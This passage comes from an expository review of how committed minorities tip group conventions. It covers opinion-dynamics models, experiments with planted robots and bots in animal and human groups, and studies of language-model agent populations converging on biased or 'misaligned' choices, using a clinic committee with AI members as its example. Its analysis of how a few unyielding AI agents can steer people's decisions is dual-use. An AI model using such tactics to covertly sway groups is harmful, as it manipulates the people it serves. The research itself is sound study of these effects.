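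Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, give a simple way to see where such thresholds come from. Their members remember the last few opinions they heard and voice the most common one. Let p be the committed share, r the frequency with which people hear A, and Φ(r) the frequency with which an ordinary member who hears A that often will say it. The population is in balance when people say A as often as they hear it:

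r = p + (1 − p)Φ(r)

If people repeat only the last opinion they heard, Φ(r) = r, and for any p above zero the equation's only solution is r = 1, which is full consensus on A. If they follow the majority of the last three opinions, Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³, the same response as the uninformed animal in the earlier example, which looked at three others and joined the larger side. People who hear A 10 per cent of the time then say it only 2.8 per cent of the time, so a rare opinion fades unless committed members keep voicing it. The equation has a solution with A in the minority as long as p is no more than one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. Above that, committed members add A faster than it fades, whatever its current share, and the whole population adopts it. Longer memories raise the threshold, to 31 per cent for 25 remembered opinions and towards 50 per cent as memory grows without limit.

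Thresholds like these describe very large populations. In a finite group with committed members on one side only, chance eventually brings everyone over to their view, even if they are a small minority, and the threshold determines how long that takes. In a committee of eight, one immovable member is a share of 12.5 per cent, below Mobilia's threshold of 17 per cent. If everyone else starts out opposed, that member needs an average of about 57 rounds to win them all over when two others must agree before someone switches, compared with 11 under plain copying. According to Mobilia's approximation for large groups, every ten people added at the same committed share roughly double the time needed. A minority below the threshold could therefore take longer than anyone could observe to win over a town. It would win over a committee much sooner, although 57 rounds may still be more than a one-hour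 meeting allows.

Kitching and colleagues show that if people respond less than proportionally, a very large population has no critical mass, meaning that no number of committed members can guarantee consensus. This is because the last few opponents keep an influence out of proportion to their number. In the table, the weak response helped the two agents gain support, but it would also stop them from winning everyone over.

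### The naming game

In the second family of models, unlike the first, people can hold both options at once. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) uses a two-option version of the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. At each step, a random speaker voices an option to a random listener. A speaker who holds both options picks one with equal chance. If the listener already holds the option, both keep it and drop the other. If not, the listener adds it to the one they hold. A share p of the population is committed to option A and never changes, and everyone else starts with option B.

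Let a be the share of people who hold only A, leaving out the committed members, b the share who hold only B, and c the share who hold both. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, these shares change as follows:

da/dt = −ab + c² + ac + 1.5pc

db/dt = −ab + c² + bc − pb

c = 1 − p − a − b

The term ab appears because a meeting between an A-holder and a B-holder leaves the listener with both. When two people who hold both meet, they settle on A or B with equal probability, which adds c² to each side. Committed members introduce A to people who hold only B (−pb) and convert people who hold both to A (1.5pc). The factor is 1.5 because people who hold both drop B every time they listen to a committed member and half the time when they speak to one.

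Someone who holds only B must therefore take two steps to convert, first learning A and then agreeing with somebody on it. While A is rare, most people who learn it soon agree with someone else on B and forget A. With 5 per cent committed, this keeps the population at a stable state in which about 89 per cent hold only B. There is also an unstable state in which about 45 per cent hold only B, and a disturbance would have to push the population past it for A to take over. As the committed share grows, the two states move towards each other. At 9.79 per cent committed, they meet and vanish, with about 65 per cent of people still holding only B, and the only stable state left is consensus on A. This is a saddle-node bifurcation like the one in Couzin's network model, except that here two states disappear instead of appearing.

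Below the threshold, the time to reach consensus grows exponentially with the size of the population, and above it the time grows only logarithmically. Xie and colleagues mention that the American civil rights movement began to rise shortly after African Americans passed 10 per cent of the population. This is weak support for the threshold, because the share of people who belong to a group is not the share who are committed campaigners.

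Real conventions sometimes last for centuries and then collapse. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms and conventions* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes footbinding in China, which the government first tried to abolish in 1665. The practice survived until the 1910s and then disappeared within about 30 years. A committed minority passing a threshold would produce this pattern, but so might a change in circumstances that affected everyone.

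The 10 per cent figure also assumes that nobody is committed to the existing convention. In *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, Sreenivasan, Xie and colleagues report that when the two sides have committed groups of equal size, either convention can remain dominant for a very long time as long as each group is below about 16.2 per cent of the population. The 10 per cent figure also assumes that committed members speak no more than anyone else. The model in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) lets them speak more often, which might describe AI members better.

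### Group meetings and reluctance to let go

People often meet in groups larger than two, and they don't always abandon an old convention as soon as they agree on a new one. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) added both features to the naming game in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*. In their main version, one member of a group says a name, and any listeners who don't know it add it to the names they know. If every listener already knows it, the group agrees on it with probability β, in which case everyone drops the other name. A low β means that ordinary members are reluctant to drop a name they know, while committed members never change, whatever the value of β.

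Iacopini and colleagues simulated this on records of who had met or worked with whom in six settings, including a workplace, a high school and the US Congress. They made 3 per cent of the members committed, well below the usual threshold. Both names remained in use when β was 0.28, but at 0.41 the committed members' name took over completely. At high values of β, the majority kept its own name.

A single committed person typically converted even a French high school of 327 people when β was 0.336, but the majority's name survived when β was 1. Reluctance to change probably helps the new name spread because reluctant people who have learned it don't forget it when a conversation settles on the old one. The new name then stays in circulation while the committed person keeps repeating it.

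The minority took over everyone across a narrower range of β in groups of five than in pairs, but the range had widened again in groups of 40. Listeners in a larger group are less likely to all know the minority's name, but each agreement converts more people at once. The result also depended on the rule for agreement. With meetings of three and 8 per cent committed, the minority failed at high β when all the listeners had to know the name, but succeeded even at β = 1 when only one had to.

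These results apply more naturally to a company where staff and AI systems keep meeting in different combinations than to a single committee, where three per cent of the members would be less than one person.

In *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017) let committed members lose or regain their commitment over time, and found that the strength of commitment changes the critical mass. Iacopini and colleagues report that the critical mass in earlier work ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, depending on the strength of commitment. The familiar 10 per cent, at the bottom of that range, applies to members who never waver. An AI member that a good argument can sometimes win over would need more allies than the standard model suggests.

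### From assumptions to people and agents

Models of this kind show which assumptions lead to which outcome. For example, undecided members in these models leave the average unchanged if they copy opinions in proportion to each opinion's support, but a critical mass appears if they discount rare opinions. We can't determine from the models which of these assumptions is true of a committee.

A difference in assumptions that nobody could detect by watching a meeting can determine whether a committed minority must reach a certain size to win. In one of Wyse and Foxall's models, members remember the last two opinions they heard, and if the two differ, they voice either with equal chance. This model has no threshold, so any committed minority wins. In a variant, members who have heard one of each switch completely to whichever opinion they hear next, and this model has a threshold of about 7 per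 cent.

Who meets whom can matter as much as how people respond. Wyse and Foxall's threshold approaches 50 per cent when everyone can meet everyone and each person follows the majority in a very long memory. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) also gave ordinary members a strict majority rule, but each saw only a few neighbours, and committed members could move between neighbourhoods. In many configurations the minority eventually converted everyone, and movement sped this up more than any other factor. A company that places the same AI system in many of its meetings might create something similar, though Shymanski and colleagues present their model as a study of mechanisms, not a prediction about any real group.

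Empirical estimates of critical mass don't settle the matter either. Iacopini and colleagues cite figures of 0.3 per cent for changes in English and Spanish usage, 25 per cent in a controlled experiment, 30 per cent in studies of gender conventions in corporate leadership, and nearly 40 per cent in observational research. Different models can reproduce different parts of this range, so matching one figure is little evidence for a model. A better test would vary how many people in a group appear to favour an option and measure directly how often an undecided person adopts it.

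For AI members, the same test would have to cover both how people respond to agents and how agents respond to people. People may give an agent's opinion more or less weight than a colleague's, whereas the basic voter model weights them equally. An agent instructed to support one site may still switch to the other. If both agents on the clinic committee can be persuaded and one person who supports south can't, simple copying implies that the whole committee, including the agents, will eventually support south.

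## Experiments with planted members in groups of animals and people

In the models, whether a stubborn minority wins depends on how everyone else responds to it. Researchers can observe that response directly in experiments. They put members whose behaviour they control into some groups and not others, or vary how many they add, so a difference in outcome is evidence that those members steered the group.

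Some of these planted members are machines or instructed accomplices. Others are ordinary participants who received private information or a different payment from the researchers. Almost none of them can talk, so they influence the others mainly through choices the others can see.

### Robots that cockroaches accept

Cockroaches given a choice between a dark shelter and a lighter one usually gather under the dark one. In *Social Integration of Robots into Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-Organized Choices*, Halloy and colleagues (2007) tested whether small robots could change that choice. Each robot carried filter paper with the chemicals cockroaches use to recognise one another, at the concentration found on a real cockroach. Tests with unscented robots showed that the scent mattered.

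The robots followed the same rule as the insects. They wandered at random, rested when they came across a shelter and stayed longer if they had company. In the model behind the experiment, each cockroach leaves a shelter at the rate

leaving rate = θ / (1 + ρ[(x + βr) / S]ⁿ)

where x cockroaches and r robots are under the shelter, S is the number of cockroaches it can hold, and θ is the leaving rate without company. The weight β is how much a robot counts compared with a cockroach, while ρ and n set how strongly company discourages leaving. If n is 2, doubling the company can cut the leaving rate to as little as a quarter. A shelter that gets slightly ahead therefore tends to stay ahead, and a few robots in the right place early on can make the difference.

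Halloy and colleagues first checked that cockroaches would still gather under one shelter with robots among them. When offered two identical shelters, groups of 12 cockroaches and four robots settled on one of them in 28 of 30 trials, much as groups of 16 cockroaches did. The researchers then made one shelter lighter and reprogrammed the robots to prefer it. In the trials where a group settled on one shelter, cockroaches alone chose the lighter one 27 per cent of the time, while mixed groups chose it 61 per cent of the time.

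In the other 39 per cent, the robots followed the cockroaches to the darker shelter. The robots preferred the lighter shelter, but they also responded to company, and whenever a group chose a shelter, the robots and the insects ended up in the same one. The robots were therefore informed members, in the sense used for the fish, rather than committed ones. A language-model agent that favours the northern clinic site but can be persuaded otherwise is more like these robots than like the zealots of the voter model.

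The size of the effect is uncertain. The cockroach groups settled in only 22 of 30 trials and chose the lighter shelter in about six of those 22, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for how often settled groups choose it is roughly 13 to 48 per cent.

### People who know where to go

*Consensus decision making in human crowds* (Dyer, Ioannou and colleagues, 2008) tested Couzin's 2005 predictions on students, visitors to a university open day and schoolchildren. Eight people stood in the middle of a circle ten metres across, with the numbers 1 to 16 around its edge. Each read a slip of paper. Most slips said only to stay with the group, but some also gave a number to walk to. Nobody could talk or gesture, and nobody knew what the other slips said. People without a number had no particular reason to go anywhere, so little was at stake.

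Groups with one informed walker got significantly closer to the chosen number than groups with none. Adding a second made no significant difference to accuracy, perhaps because groups with one were already very accurate. Groups without an informed walker often went round in circles.

Dyer and colleagues then sent informed walkers to opposite sides of the circle. The larger side usually won, as the 2005 model predicted. It won in 15 of 20 groups with three against two, in 10 of 12 with four against two, and in nine of 12 with three against one. In the three-against-one trials, the lone walker won once and two groups finished near neither target.

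When the sides were equal in number, the pair that started closer together was also more likely to win. Groups in which two people beat three were no slower than the others, taking a median of 9 seconds against 11. Dyer and colleagues suggest that one side gets ahead very early, and the group then has too much momentum for the other side to turn it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about groups that disagree badly, because the three times a group split up, the researchers reminded its members to stay together and ran the trial again. People also took part in several trials, so someone who had been given a number once could guess that others might have one later, although the researchers found no sign that this changed the results.

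Similar results hold in larger crowds and when participants are paid. Dyer, Johansson and colleagues (2009), in *Leadership, consensus decision making and collective behaviour in humans*, found that a small informed minority could guide crowds of 100 and 200 people. Boos, Pritz and colleagues (2014), in *Leadership in Moving Human Groups*, paid people to reach goals on a virtual playing field and found that a minority led a majority by movement alone.

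People in these experiments did more than the simulated leaders, who only lean towards a target. Some of Dyer's informed walkers glanced over their shoulders at the group or walked backwards while facing it. In Coucke and colleagues' circle task, one informed participant left the correct circle, went to the majority at a wrong one and then returned, and the others gradually followed. Coucke and colleagues present this as an anecdote, but it suggests people look for ways to persuade even when they can only move.

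### Consistency

A minority may influence the majority by repeating itself. The psychologist Serge Moscovici tested this in 1969 with Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux by planting a minority in each group, where Asch had planted a majority. Groups of six named the colours of blue slides aloud. Two of the six were secretly accomplices and called the slides green. When the accomplices said green every time, some of the others began to say it too, although most of their answers remained correct. When the accomplices sometimes said blue, they had almost no effect.

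Both versions had the same number of accomplices, so the difference came from their consistency. But the group did not have to agree on anything, and nobody gained or lost anything by what they answered. The accomplices influenced individuals, but no group as a whole switched to green, so the experiment isn't evidence that two consistent members can decide what a group of six does.

### Numbers and the 25 per cent threshold

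In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) varied the number of planted members while keeping their consistency fixed. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30, including the planted members. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed them a picture of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. They then saw what their partner had typed, but nothing about the rest of the group.

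Every group soon settled on one name. From then on, the planted members always typed a different one, such as "Mary". The other participants did not know how large the group was and could not tell planted members from anyone else.

In five groups, planted members made up at most 21 per cent, and by the final round an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants had adopted the new name. In the other five groups, planted members made up between 25 and 31 per cent. At 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other participants adopted the name, and at 31 per cent all of them did. Two of the groups differed by a single planted member, and most of the other participants adopted the name only in the group with the extra member.

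The researchers had predicted a threshold of about this size. Their model assumes that people type the name they have seen most often in their last few rounds, as in the models of Wyse and Foxall. Data from earlier experiments suggested that people remember about 12 rounds, which puts the threshold at 24.2 per cent in a large population. The naming game's 10 per cent threshold fits the results much worse, since every minority below 25 per cent failed.

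The same rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of individual choices. This is some evidence that people in this game followed the majority, but it is weaker than it sounds, because when most of a group uses one name, the predictions of almost any rule that favours common names will usually be correct.

The sharpness of the threshold remains uncertain. No group had between 21 and 25 per cent planted members, and groups played for only about 45 rounds on average. Over so short a time, the tipping point in the model could fall anywhere from 20 to 30 per cent. Some later work reports the number less carefully. For example, *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* gives it as approximately 20 per cent, slightly below the largest minority that failed.

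Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. Their participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, but people often care which convention their group adopts. In the study's simulations, a minority could still succeed when everyone else valued the old convention twice as much as the new one, but the minority had to be larger. When everyone else valued the new convention twice as much, a minority of less than 10 per cent was enough.

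Two agents on a committee of eight also make up 25 per cent, but they would be in a different position from Centola's planted members. A committee member hears all the others at once, probably cares which site the committee picks, and earns nothing for agreeing with the next person who speaks.

### Position in a network

A minority can also gain influence through its connections. Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, seated 36 students at separate screens and linked them in a virtual network. Each student chose red or blue and could see only their neighbours' current choices. The students earned money only if all 36 agreed within a minute. Each earned more if the group agreed on one colour than on the other, either $1.25 against $0.75 or $1.50 against $0.50.

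In 27 of the 81 games, the researchers gave one preference to the six, nine or 14 students with the most connections and the opposite preference to everyone else. Twenty-four of these games ended in agreement, all on the minority's colour. The majority's colour usually took an early lead, then lost it as the well-connected students held out.

These students were neither accomplices nor natural leaders. The software assigned positions at random before each game, so someone with many connections in one game might have few in the next. The screen showed how many connections each neighbour had. After the session, 27 of the 36 said they had followed well-connected neighbours, been more stubborn when well connected themselves, or both. Being well connected therefore helped the minority partly because more people could see its choices, and partly because people were more willing to follow well-connected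 neighbours.

Students who stuck to their preferred colour in the first nine seconds, when most of their neighbours had chosen the other, tended to earn more over the session (a correlation of 0.55). But even the highest earner gave way in 27 of the 55 games that ended in agreement. A student who never gave way would have risked losing the payment for everyone, including themselves. Software has no such reason to yield, so people who stand to lose money may yield to it. Kearns and colleagues did not test this, but unanimity rules seem likely to favour a member who doesn't mind if the group fails.

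In 27 games, one side cared more about the colour because the gap between its two payments was larger. Twenty-two of these games ended in agreement, and the side that cared more won 18 of those 22. This is the closest human result to the first half of Couzin's finding, in which a side gains control by caring more. The games don't isolate the effect of preference strength, though, because nine of the 27 also had a well-connected minority.

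In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) gave all players the same number of connections so they could study the effect of placement alone. They divided 24 players into two parties of 12 and gave them four minutes to vote. Each player saw a running poll of six others' voting intentions and could switch sides at any time. Players earned most if their own party finished with more than 60 per cent of the vote, a quarter as much if the other party did, and nothing if neither did. Players whose side was clearly losing therefore had a reason to switch.

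Every player appeared in the same number of polls, but a party could still gain if its members appeared in the right ones. If four of the six people in an opponent's poll intend to vote for a party, the poll shows that party at 67 per cent, enough to win. A fifth or sixth supporter would be wasted in that poll but might tip someone else's. When the researchers arranged the network to favour one party in this way, it averaged 57 per cent of the vote and won more often than its opponent.

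The researchers then tried automated voters that always backed their own party. When six of these bots held places in the network that favoured one party, that party averaged 53 per cent of the vote. The shift in votes was statistically significant, but the increase in the party's wins was not (p = 0.2). When both parties had bots in such places, every game ended in deadlock, compared with about half of the games on an ordinary network. The bots caused deadlock more reliably than they won games. Two departments could also reach deadlock if each brought an AI system that always backed its own side to a joint committee, although the experiment's 60 per cent rule made deadlock more likely than a simple majority rule would.

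Six bots are a quarter of 24 players, the same share that overturned conventions in Centola's experiment, but they moved the average vote only three points from an even split. This is partly because the bots replaced party members who would often have voted the same way. The people on the other side also had a reason to hold out, because they earned four times as much if their own party won. Centola's participants had no reason to prefer the old name once enough of their partners stopped using it. Comparing two games this different proves little, but it is a further reason not to apply the 25 per cent figure to decisions in which people have interests of their own.

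The players could see the bots' votes only as part of a poll, where they looked like anyone else's. Most of the experiments with planted members hid them in a similar way, which affects what the results imply about AI.

### Bots that push for nothing

Planted members can also change a group without favouring any outcome. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) used a game in which each player must pick a different colour from their neighbours. Groups can get stuck because a choice that suits one player and their neighbours may leave a conflict elsewhere in the network that nobody nearby can fix. An occasional random choice may help the group get unstuck.

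The experiment had 4,000 participants in 230 networks of 20. Thirty networks had only people, and 200 included three bots. The bots apparently took the places of three people in each network, since 30 × 20 + 200 × 17 = 4,000. Each participant received $2 plus a bonus of up to $3, which shrank the longer the group took.

Bots that made a few random choices and held central positions cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent. They also changed how the people played with one another, so the benefit spread beyond the players directly connected to them. The game had no competing sides, and the bots affected only how quickly a group succeeded. Central positions gave them influence, as in Kearns's games, but they helped by being slightly inconsistent, whereas Moscovici's accomplices had succeeded by being consistent.

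In a later study, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis found that even one simple bot could increase cooperation by changing who was connected to whom. The bots worked even when the researchers identified them as bots. A machine can therefore influence people who know it is a machine, at least when it acts on their connections rather than their opinions.

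### Would undecided people protect the majority?

No experiment seems to have tested directly whether uninformed people return control to a majority, as untrained fish did. Such a test would need a minority that cares more than the majority, and groups that differ in how many members have no preference. Each of the human experiments has some of these features.

Coucke and colleagues note that in earlier studies of moving crowds, groups reached consensus more often when some members began without an opinion. But a group can reach consensus more often without the majority getting its way more often. Dyer and colleagues included uninformed walkers in every group and gave both sides the same instruction, so neither side had a stronger preference. The number of uninformed walkers also changed only when the split between the sides did. Groups split four to two had two uninformed walkers, and groups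 split three to one had four.

Nearly all of Centola's ordinary participants were uninformed in the technical sense, because they wanted to match their partners and didn't care which name they used. They resisted every minority of up to 21 per cent but mostly gave way at 25 per cent. Since the majority had no preference between names, their resistance only protected the name that had come first.

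Kearns's game could supply the missing test with one addition. Six players could earn $1.25 or $0.75 and prefer blue, five could earn $1.50 or $0.50 and prefer red, and a varying number could earn $1 for either colour. The result would depend on how the neutral players responded to the others. Kearns and colleagues found that a simple rule roughly reproduced how long their games took, with a correlation of 0.60 between simulated and real times. Under this rule, a player chooses a colour with a probability proportional to the payment for it multiplied by the share of neighbours showing it:

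probability of blue = w(blue) × f(blue) / [w(blue) × f(blue) + w(red) × f(red)]

A neutral player is paid the same for either colour, so the payments cancel out and the player chooses each colour in proportion to the number of neighbours showing it. The rule implies that if everyone could see everyone else, the five players who prefer red would bring support for red to about 86 per cent on average. As in the voter model, adding neutral players would not change that average.

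If neutral players instead follow the majority, as in the earlier rule of looking at three others, ten of them are enough to make agreement on blue stable too. But the group would reach it only if support for blue began above about two-thirds, and with these payments it would start closer to half, so the minority would still win. A fair test would need a smaller difference in pay, close to the point where the minority only just wins, because in the models uninformed members change the outcome only near that point.

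The two sets of results don't settle whether undecided committee members would respond in proportion to their neighbours' choices, as Kearns's simulated players do, or follow the majority, which is the rule that fits Centola's participants.

### From simple bots to AI that can talk

A conversing AI could probably influence a group more than simple bots do, because it has many more ways to persuade. Stewart's bots could only show a vote, and they showed the same one whatever the other players did. A language-model agent can report that the southern site floods, or ask a hesitant member what worries her and address that worry. Coucke's participant achieved something similar with movement alone, by going over to the majority and bringing it back. An agent that speaks in a meeting also reaches everyone in the room, whereas the researchers had to choose positions carefully to give Stewart's bots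 more influence.

In other respects the experiments may overstate the effect. They gave people little information except other people's choices. A face has no correct name, and participants earned money for matching, so following the others was sensible. Members of the clinic committee can visit the sites and read the budget. They can also talk to each other without the agents, which Centola's participants couldn't do.

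The planted members were also hard to identify. Cockroaches accepted robots that smelled like cockroaches, and Centola's participants couldn't tell who was planted. If people know that two of the voices supporting the northern site are instances of the same model, they may count them as one voice or ignore them. The bots that still worked after being identified changed the links between players and did not argue for an option, so we can't tell from that result how much people would discount an AI's opinion.

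A bot that can only vote also gives no reasons for others to criticize. An agent that gives reasons may persuade someone, but others can point out when its reasons are bad, and it may concede a point. Moscovici's accomplices lost nearly all their influence when they wavered, and an agent that agrees with whoever spoke last might have just as little.

These differences matter less for some decisions than for others. If colleagues are choosing between two names for a project and mainly want to use the same one, their situation resembles Centola's game, and a few AI systems that always write one of the names could settle the choice without giving a reason. Choosing a clinic site is less like any of these games, because people have their own information and interests and the AI systems would have to defend their position.

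## Experiments on groups made up only of language models

The robots and bots in the planted-member experiments did what researchers had programmed them to do. A language-model agent that joins a committee without instructions may respond to the others in ways nobody planned. Researchers can easily measure those responses in groups made up only of such agents, and see whether an agent follows the majority, holds out against it or leans towards one option from the start.

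### Neutral agents in groups that take sides

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play the naming game. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their own last five rounds, but their prompt did not mention a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the groups still settled on a single letter.

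Some letters won far more often than others, even though the letters were interchangeable. Individual agents' preferences did not always explain this. When the only choices were Q and M, none of the four models significantly favoured either letter on its first turn, but groups of every model favoured one of them.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the imbalance appeared on an agent's third turn. An agent that had just matched its partner nearly always kept its letter, and one that had just failed to match nearly always switched. After two failures, however, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. M therefore gained a small lead, which grew as more agents met others already using it.

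Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, then varied the number of agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. The agents chose between pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, and used those probabilities to simulate groups of up to many thousands of agents. Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, reverse it, or create one where none had existed. Single agents showed almost no preference between "her" and "his" in any of the four models, but groups of agents running two of the models converged on "her", and groups running the other two converged on "his".

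Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, but they agreed on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten and 98 per cent with a hundred. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more. A company that tests one copy of a model and finds it neutral therefore can't assume that ten copies working together will be neutral. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short reasons for their choices, groups still developed preferences that grew with size, but the researchers have not yet fully tested whether reversals also still occur.

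### Overturning a convention among agents

Ashery and colleagues also let groups settle on a letter and then added committed agents that always played the other one. The smallest committed share that overturned a convention was 2 per cent, or one agent in a population of 48, and the largest share needed was 67 per cent, a majority. The share needed depended on the model and on which letter the group already used, because the letter that groups tended to favour was harder to dislodge. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

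Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but tests on other models give a similarly wide range. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated critical masses for four small open models, each in very large populations that chose between words for emotions. In one model, a committed minority of 3 per cent could move the population from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent. For another pair of words, the figures were 21 and 29 per cent. Some conventions collapsed without any committed opponents, and others survived however many there were.

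In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game on 12 open models in groups of 24. He could estimate a critical mass for seven of them, and none of the estimates fell between 21 and 25 per cent, the range in which Centola's human groups tipped. Two models tipped at 20 per cent, five needed 30 per cent or more, and two others did not tip even at 40 per cent.

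These results make it implausible that a single critical mass applies to all AI agents. They also suggest that an AI member might be easy to move from the southern clinic site to the northern one but very hard to move back. However, the researchers fixed the committed agents' answers in advance, so the experiments measured how ordinary agents respond to a committed member. They did not test whether a language model told to support one option would keep supporting it.

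Critics have objected that the models may be reproducing naming experiments from their training data. Bin Tareaf found that a shared list order can also act as a shortcut to agreement. In his first runs, all the agents saw the same names in the same order, and six models reached agreement as early as his method could detect it, apparently without negotiation. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, most models took longer but still converged on the same name. The agents had started with a shared preference for that name, but they still had to negotiate, which the shared list order had hidden. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the beginning, so list order can't explain their results.

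### Measuring the pull of the majority

In the naming game, agents learn about the group one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, used a set-up closer to a committee, where members can usually see what everyone else supports. (Science Advances published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.) Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current option, and prompted it to choose one to support. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and the prompt did not tell them to agree.

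The researchers counted how often an agent chose the first option at each level of support. If N₊ agents out of N hold that option and N₋ hold the other, the balance of opinion is m = (N₊ − N₋) / N, and the results for nearly every model fitted the curve

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The number β, which they call the majority force, sets how steep the curve is. Suppose 60 per cent of the group hold an option, so that m is 0.2. An agent chooses it 60 per cent of the time if β is 1, 69 per cent if β is 2 and 82 per cent if β is 3.75. A β of 1 is therefore close to plain copying when opinion is fairly evenly divided, and a higher β means the agent follows the majority.

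In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that did not fit the curve, going slightly against the majority when opinion was almost evenly split. For most models, β fell as the group grew. Reliable agreement requires β to be above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. β fell below this threshold at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group size tested.

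De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the 200 or so relationships that a person can maintain. The comparison is loose, because reading a list of 1,000 answers is very different from knowing 200 people. For a committee, the limits hardly matter, since the formula requires a β of only about 1 for a group of eight. The steepness of the agents' response matters more. With a β of 3.75, an agent that sees five colleagues on one side and two on the other joins the five 96 per cent of the time. In Hartnett's model, undecided members with a very steep response could strengthen a stubborn minority that took an early lead, so the original majority may not win even if AI members strongly follow the majority.

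### When the majority and the model's leaning conflict

Meaningless options leave out the positions that models acquire in training. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the list experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. The same curve fitted once they added a term h for the model's own leaning:

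P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

An agent with an h of 0.2 treats an evenly split group as if it were split 60 to 40 in favour of the option the agent leans towards. The agent is neutral only when the other option leads 60 to 40.

If β is large enough and h small enough, a group can get stuck on the option its members lean against. In a very large group this is possible when β is above 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

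When β is 2, the limit is about 0.27. Agents just inside this limit would reject the option about three times in four if the group were evenly split, but they keep supporting it because nearly all the other agents do.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents consistently converged on "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between that and "biological sex classification". When 90 per cent of the agents started with "biological sex classification", almost every run ended there instead. Gemma's leaning towards "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" was so strong that the groups moved to renewable energy from every starting point. Gemma groups could get stuck on the disfavoured opinion for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. To check the formula, De Marzo and colleagues used 20 pairs for each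 model and started groups with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

Stubborn agents could permanently change a group's choice even if they were later removed. Adding 35 of them to 50 ordinary Gemma agents moved the ordinary agents to "biological sex classification", and they stayed there after the stubborn agents had gone. Those 35 made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group, but for some pairs of options fewer than 10 per cent were enough. "Misalignment" here means only that a group settles on the opposite option from the one it would have reached from an even start. The term would apply equally to a group stuck on pasta when its members lean towards pizza, which was one of the pairs.

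The results of the two list experiments differed on the effect of group size. In the 2026 study, β stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while leanings weakened. The researchers tested group size with only three models and three opinion pairs, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from newer models or from meaningful options.

*Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) let agents argue, which neither of the previous experiments did. It gave pairs of agents starting opinions on 12 statements and had them exchange arguments for five rounds. In most of the six models, the model's default position on the topic best predicted how an agent's opinion would shift, and the partner's influence came second. The partner's influence tended to be larger in GPT-4o and Grok, the two most capable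 models, although these two models' opinions also moved least overall. Some agents abandoned their assigned opinion before the discussion began. An agent assigned to support the northern site may therefore be much less committed than the zealots of the mathematical models, especially if its training inclines it against that site.

### Can a language model be an uninformed member?

An uninformed member has no preference among the options and goes by what the others do. Many language models follow the others, at least when they can see a list of opinions, but they often have preferences too. Even when the options were arbitrary letters, De Marzo and colleagues had to swap the labels at random to cancel small preferences. With "yes" and "no", the preference for "yes" was so strong that swapping did not remove it. If a committee asks its AI members whether to approve the northern site, yes or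 no, they may lean towards approval for reasons unrelated to the site.

Suppose the six people on the clinic committee are split three to three, and two agents vote after seeing only the people's positions. Both agents have a β of 2, chosen for illustration. If they have no leaning, they both back north 25 per cent of the time and both back south equally often. If both lean north with an h of 0.2, they both back north 48 per cent of the time and both back south 10 per cent. Their leaning steers the committee towards north, even though nobody told them to favour it.

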